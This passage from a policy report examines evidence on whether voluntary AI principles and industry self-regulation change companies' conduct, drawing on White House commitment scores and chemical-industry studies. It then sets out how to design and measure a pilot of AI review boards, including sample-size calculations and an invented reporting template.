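Two other pieces of evidence support the interviewees' complaints. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. The researchers also cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor could give that answer after a single ignored recommendation, so this doesn't mean that companies ignored 80%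 of the recommendations.

### Scoring companies on their White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and publicly reporting the models' limitations.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

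The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%), though it had signed only months before the cut-off.

These scores measure disclosure. A company that began testing its models for biological risks because of the commitment, but kept the tests secret, would get no point. A company that had published such tests for years and would have continued anyway would get the point, although the commitment changed nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments.

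Some high scores also mean less than they seem to. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies got credit automatically because they did not make models that produce either. The average among the other half was 84%. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies would have reported this anyway to sell their models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

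The indicator closest to a decision gate was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection got this point, for building the team's assessments into launch preparations and authorising the team to block malicious users. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted this kind of early, formal role. But Microsoft scored zero despite having publicly described reviews that led it to turn down work, so a zero is weak evidence that a company's reviewers lack power.

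With only 16 companies, one company's score can noticeably change an average. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is 0% in the text and 100% in the table.

The study also has no scores from before the commitments. Its automated search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for a measure it introduced six months before signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects which companies chose to sign early rather than an effect of signing.

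### The chemical industry's volunteers

Unlike Wang and colleagues, researchers who studied the US chemical industry had measurements from before a voluntary programme began and a large group of companies that never joined. The industry's trade association adopted the programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

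Responsible Care was vague, like many AI principles. It had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no limit on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but they could meet that requirement by using less office paper. They assessed themselves once a year. When King and Lenox (2000) evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

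They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

This adjustment matters because members tended to be larger and to work in dirtier branches of the industry. Even after the adjustment, companies that polluted more than similar competitors were more likely to be members. Differences that existed before the programme began would therefore have looked like its effects in a simple comparison of pollution levels.

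To reduce this problem, King and Lenox compared how quickly companies improved, and whether that pace changed when the programme started. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. After 1989, the annual rate at which companies cut their emissions rose by 10.8 percentage points among non-members, but only by about 1.7 points among members:

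estimated effect = 1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 percentage points a year

Judging by the comparison group, members therefore improved more slowly than they would have without the programme. The method assumes that both groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That could be wrong if, for example, members had already made the cheapest cuts.

King and Lenox also used fixed effects, which compare each company with itself over time. This removes the influence of differences between companies that stay constant, such as unusually careful management. However, companies that belonged throughout the period add little to the estimate of membership's effect, so it depends on the few that joined or left. When King and Lenox applied this method to relative emissions after 1989, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the programme probably did not speed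 up improvement, but were more cautious about saying that it slowed improvement.

Responsible Care may also have helped by putting pressure on non-members. If campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme, those companies may have improved as a result. Comparing members with non-members would then make the programme look less effective than it was.

Members' success stories would probably have given a very different impression. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, so many members could have truthfully reported large reductions after joining. The comparison group shows why those reductions would not have been evidence that the programme worked. AI companies' case studies have the same weakness, because testing methods and safeguards are improving across the AI industry.

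### When outside audits were added

The trade association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) measured the effect of membership before 2005, as did *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) measured the effect of certification, as did *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018). All four studies used non-members for comparison.

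| Study | Years | Plants | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Effect of membership on pollution | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Effect of membership on accidents | 69.3% fewer accidents in the main estimate |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 821 | Effect of certification on emissions | No detectable effect |
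| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | Effect of certification on accidents | No detectable effect |

The two studies of membership used instrumental variables to account for self-selection. These are factors that influence whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect the result. In the pollution study, one was whether the company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. The method fails if association members differed in some other way that affected their pollution.

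The accident result is the best evidence that a voluntary code without compulsory audits can change conduct, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate is 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same.

Companies' own interests might explain why members had fewer accidents but more pollution. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its workers, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. If this explanation is right, AI principles should have more effect on failures that embarrass a company or lose it customers than on harms to people who never use its products.

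The weak results for certification are surprising, because many critics of voluntary codes recommend outside audits. The audits may have had an effect too small to detect, or they may have checked the wrong thing. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*, they confirm that companies have implemented the programme's requirements. If those requirements concern management practices, a plant can pass without polluting less. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI review committee meets every fortnight without learning whether it has ever changed a product.

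This explanation can't be complete, however, because another programme with independent certification had better results. Organisations can choose to have outside auditors certify that they meet ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental effects. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, an evaluation covering thousands of US manufacturing plants, found that cleaner plants were more likely to adopt the standard and that they improved further afterwards. Responsible Care imposed certification on existing members, but these plants chose ISO 14001, and some may have been planning to improve anyway.

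Good evidence that voluntary certification in general brings benefits is scarce. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 studies of schemes that certify goods and services as sustainable. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found environmental or social benefits.

### When someone could impose a penalty

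An audit has more force if failing it has consequences. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body that assesses nuclear plants. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown, which counts as a "stop" on the scale used for AI projects.

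King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed case study without a comparison group. The nuclear industry also had few companies and limited competition. AI companies compete much harder, so one that delays a product has more to lose. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective voluntary programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside checks as well.

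Legal enforcement may also matter most for the companies that voluntary codes are least likely to change. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement. If AI companies behave similarly, a successful pilot among careful volunteers would be a poor guide to how the same principles would work at a careless company.

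## How to run a pilot that could show principles constrain deployment

An official or company starting a pilot can answer many of the questions earlier pilots left open, mostly by keeping better records. The seven steps below assume that a review board will assess real projects against a list of principles.

### Step 1: Enrol projects before the launch decision

A review can't change a decision already made, and 16 of the 17 applications in Singapore's testing pilot were already live. The Australian agency pilot had the opposite problem, because most of its projects were still exploratory. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) planned that pilot for two months and extended it to three, but AI projects often take many more months to develop and approve.

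Organisers should therefore pick projects whose launch decision will fall within the pilot, which will probably need to run for a year. If too few projects qualify, they can add live systems that face another decision, such as a contract renewal or an expansion to new customers. They should count these systems separately, since a team that already depends on a system will resist losing it.

### Step 2: List every project, including those that teams drop

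A pilot that lists only finished projects may leave out the refusals it is meant to detect, and it lacks the total needed to calculate how often they occur. US federal agencies keep a fuller list. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires most agencies to list AI uses in development, on trial, in operation or retired. They reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, roughly 9% of them retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

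Even this list can omit refusals, because a use counts as retired only if it appeared in the previous year's inventory. A project that an agency proposes in January and refuses in October may never appear. A pilot can avoid this by giving each project a permanent number on the day its team first asks for money or data.

Organisers also need to define a "project" at the start. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because the agency began to include research projects it had previously left out. The simplest adequate list is a shared spreadsheet with each project's number, one-line description, start date and current status.

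### Step 3: Record the intended decision before the review

Once a team knows what the reviewers wanted, it may remember its original plan differently. Cancer researchers faced a similar problem when they studied whether PET scans change treatment. *How 18F-FDG-PET/CT Affects Clinical Management of Patients with Germ Cell Tumors* describes a registry in which doctors wrote down what they would do if the scan were not available, then answered the same questions after they received the results. According to *PET/CT in Oncology*, scans affected the plans for over 30% of patients in a US registry of more than 300,000.

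An AI team could write down what it would launch, when and for whom if there were no review. Some teams might exaggerate their plans to have something to give up, so the record should include proof that the plan was serious, such as a budget or a customer contract. A team with no time for a new form can email its existing project plan to someone outside the team before the review starts.

The US registry did not measure whether the changed plans helped patients. Similarly, an AI pilot with good records could show that decisions changed without showing that they improved.

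### Step 4: Fix in advance what would delay or stop a launch

Reviewers who set a threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the project passes. A rule written beforehand might, for example, delay a launch if the system wrongly rejects one group of applicants at least 5 percentage points more often than another. Publicly registering such plans in advance is called preregistration. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends it for AI field trials and notes that AI conferences don't require it.

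The rule must also specify which projects it covers, because a team can escape a strict rule by reclassifying its project. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply required safeguards to their "high-impact" AI uses or end those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Labor paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back to development.

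Other agencies reclassified their projects instead. The Department of Energy decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The new classifications may be correct, since office software is rarely dangerous, but outsiders can't easily tell. A pilot should set each project's category at enrolment and log any later change with the reason. If organisers can't agree on a full set of rules, they can write one rule for the worst plausible harm and leave the rest to the reviewers' judgement.

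### Step 5: Log each outcome with its reason and cost

A good log makes it harder for a company to credit its principles with ordinary improvements. Reviewers should complete each entry within days of the decision, and include:

- what they asked the team to change, even if the team refused
- which principle they cited
- any legal, financial or technical reason to make the same change
- what the team gave up in money, time or performance
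- who made the final decision

The US inventory has no field for the reason an agency retired a use, so its roughly 320 retired entries could be ethical refusals, failed experiments or expired contracts. Reviewers can record the burden of a change approximately, such as "a two-month delay". To save work, they can write full entries for changed and stopped projects and only tick a box for those they approve as planned.

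### Step 6: Give an outsider access to the log

An outsider can catch flattering entries, but has less reason to report them if chosen and paid by the organisation under review. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had an independent agency recheck some of their readings.

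Auditors hired by the plants reported that a pollutant was within the limit 29 percentage points more often than rechecks showed. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, and the plants also cut their pollution. The experiment combined several reforms, so it doesn't show how well any one of them would work alone. An AI reviewer's reasons are harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so the outsider needs the emails and minutes as well as the log.

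Low fees may have been part of the problem in Gujarat. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost around 40,000. A pilot with a small budget would do better to pay for a thorough check of ten entries than a quick look at all of them. The outsider should choose the ten at random, without warning the teams.

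### Step 7: Check again after a year

A team can restore a removed feature after the review ends. The DTA's pilot was too short to test whether agencies would follow the draft form's requirement to reassess a project after a major change.

A year after each decision, someone should compare the live system with the log. They should also search the list for new projects that resemble the stopped ones, in case a stopped project has returned under another name. Permanent project numbers make this much easier, but some US agencies still don't maintain them. If nobody can inspect every system, the organisers can ask the owner of each changed project for a current screenshot or a copy of its settings.

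### Random assignment, staggered starts or records alone

Teams often change their plans without any review. To find out how often, organisers need a comparison group.

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence. The organisers give every project the usual legal and security checks, then choose half at random for an additional review against the principles. If the difference in outcomes is too large to be chance, the additional review probably caused it. Safety inspectors in California have already chosen workplaces at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin argue in *Randomizing Law* that governments should test many more rules by assigning people or firms to them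 at random.

The result would apply only to the kind of review the organisers tested. A trial with a powerful review board, for example, wouldn't show that the same principles work at a company whose board can only advise. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the same point about medical trials, which test a particular combination of AI model, clinicians and working methods. Developers may also apply what they learn in one review to projects in the other group, which would make the review look less effective than it is. Assigning whole teams to each group, instead of single projects, reduces this problem.

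It would be unfair to withhold the review from a project that could seriously hurt people if the organisers already believe the review would prevent harm. They can review all the high-risk projects and randomise the rest. A company with only two or three teams has too few to assign at random.

A pilot could send every project to two panels, only one of which uses the principles, so that no project goes without a review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a similar experiment at the machine learning conference ICML that year, which randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on the use of language models. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper. Comparing the two panels would show whether the principles change what reviewers recommend, but not whether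 executives would follow the recommendations.

**Staggered start dates** suit an organisation that will introduce the review everywhere but can't train every team at once. The teams start in a random order, and each month the organisers compare those that have started with those still waiting. This design, called a stepped wedge trial, can estimate the review's average effect if the analysis allows for changes over time.

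This design can be unfair too. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) write in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* that researchers can't justify a delay only to measure an effect unless they are genuinely uncertain about the benefit. The design also takes a lot of work, because organisers must repeat the training and keep the waiting teams involved. Managers may also want the riskiest teams to go first. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) explain in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* that this order generally makes it impossible to separate trends over time from the effects of who started when.

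**Before-and-after records alone** are cheap and treat every team equally. With a dated plan and a good log, they can show that a principle changed a particular decision. They are much less reliable for estimating an average effect, as studies of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist show. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (De Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 of these studies. In an early before-and-after study across eight countries, the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. In a far larger one, at 101 Canadian hospitals, the share went from 3.86% to 3.82%, a difference that could easily be chance.

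In a staggered trial in Norway, the rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, so the checklist may well help in some hospitals. But only four of the 25 studies had a comparison group from the same period, and de Jager and colleagues thought many of the reported improvements might have had other causes.

### How many projects a pilot needs

Researchers often plan a trial to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means that it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two percentages:

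n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of projects in each group, p₁ is the rate without the principles and p₂ is the rate with them. The squared term is about 7.85.

- **Stops rise from 5% to 15%:** 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 137 projects per group
- **Changes rise from 20% to 41%:** 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2419) ÷ 0.21² ≈ 72 projects per group

The 41% is the share of surveys in the Australian agency pilot that reported a change, and the 20% is invented. Naqvi and colleagues warn against planning a trial around the effect seen in a small pilot, because such estimates are unstable. If the principles raised the rate of changes from 20% to only 30%, the trial would need about 290 projects per group.

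If the organisers assign whole teams, they will also need more projects, because projects from the same team tend to have similar outcomes and so each one adds less information. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of projects per team and ICC measures how similar their outcomes are. With five projects per team and an assumed ICC of 0.05, it rises by 20%, from 137 to about 165 per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise the original 137 to about 233.

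The earlier pilots were far smaller. The table shows how many reviewed projects would have had to stop for the difference between reviewed and unreviewed projects to be significant at the 5% level in Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The figures are based on three assumptions: each participant brought one project, the organisers reviewed about half of the projects, and none of the unreviewed projects stopped.

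| Pilot | Participants | Reviewed and not reviewed | Stops needed among reviewed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian companies | 6 | 3 and 3 | Impossible, even if all 3 stopped |
| Singapore testing | 17 | 9 and 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Australian agencies | 21 | 11 and 10 | 5 of 11 |

A review that stopped about half of all projects would be extremely strict, so none of these pilots could have detected a realistic effect on stops. The agency pilot had more projects than participants, but with its 43 assessments split into two groups, it would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the rise in changes from 20% to 41%.

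Some organisations could realistically reach 274 projects, or 137 per group. Microsoft's reviewers handle more than 450 sensitive cases a year, so they would reach that number in about seven months. The 21 Australian agencies would need to contribute about 13 projects each, which is a lot when ten of them reported only one assessment. Smaller organisations could use the same log for several years or combine their results. Until they have enough projects, they can document individual decisions that the principles changed.

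### Publication and trade secrets

Companies can reasonably withhold log details that would expose unreleased products or help attackers, but those risks don't justify withholding the totals. OMB lets agencies remove only the details they can't release, requires them to publish the rest, and doesn't accept embarrassment as a reason for secrecy. An agency that waives a safeguard for a use it keeps secret must still publish the number of such uses and how many requirements it waived for each.

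A pilot's organisers could do the same by letting the outsider read the full log under a confidentiality agreement and publishing only the number of projects with each outcome. If a company has so few projects that a total would identify one, the organisers can combine its figures with those of other participants or wait until the product launches to publish them.

### Token refusals

If organisers reward stopped projects, teams can propose projects that nobody wants and let the reviewers refuse them. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to expect cheating when the stakes are high, because Duflo and colleagues found that auditors filed false reports most often for the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty.

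A pilot should therefore never set a target for stops. It should publish the cost of each stop, or a range if the exact figure is confidential. A token project would probably have no budget, customer or launch date in its original plan, so the outsider can identify it from the record made before the review. If a company reports ten refusals and the outsider finds that eight of the projects had no budget, the company should still list all ten, but only the other two would be good evidence that its principles constrain it.

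### Finding volunteers

A strict pilot may attract fewer volunteers, and those it attracts may be unusually careful. Several agencies asked to join the DTA's pilot after it had begun, and four did, so officials don't avoid all extra scrutiny. But that pilot was not very strict, and other priorities still took staff away from it.

The work is also manageable for most projects. In nearly 90% of the DTA's surveys, officials reported completing the form within five working days, although most of the assessments were simple. One assessment took more than 20 working days and involved over 20 officials. Organisers could pay for the outsider and some of the staff time, and promise not to rank participants. They should also publish how many organisations they invited and how many joined. If too few join, a government can require its own agencies to take part, and a company can require its product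 teams to.

### A completed reporting template

In the invented example below, five city councils reviewed 40 AI projects over a year. They kept dated plans but had no comparison group. The first table counts each project once, under its most significant outcome.

| Outcome | Projects | Principles changed the decision | Something else explains it | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved as planned | 20 | – | – | – |
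| Design change | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Restriction | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stopped by reviewers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Withdrawn before review | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Still waiting for review | 2 | – | – | – |
| **Total (denominator)** | **40** | **6** | **9** | **3** |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main result | In these five councils, the principles changed 6 of 40 decisions (15%) in one year. The true number could be as high as 11 (27.5%), depending on the 3 unknown causes and 2 waiting projects. |
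| Participation | The organisers invited 12 councils and 5 joined. |
| Enrolment | Every project was within nine months of a launch decision. |
| Rules set in advance | Seven projects broke a rule. Reviewers restricted or stopped six, and a chief executive overrode them on the seventh. |
| Changes of category | One team moved its project from high to medium risk after removing health data. |
| Reasons for withdrawal | Two teams lost funding, one lost its supplier and one withdrew after advice that cited the privacy principle. |
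| Cost of the six changed decisions | The councils gave up about $400,000 in expected savings and delayed two launches by three months. |
| Outside check | A university evaluator, paid by the state government, compared ten random entries with emails and minutes. She changed one cause to "unknown". |
| Details withheld | The councils withheld three suppliers' names and two security findings. |
| One year later | Five of the six changes remain. One council restored a removed feature after seven months, so that effect now counts as a delay. |
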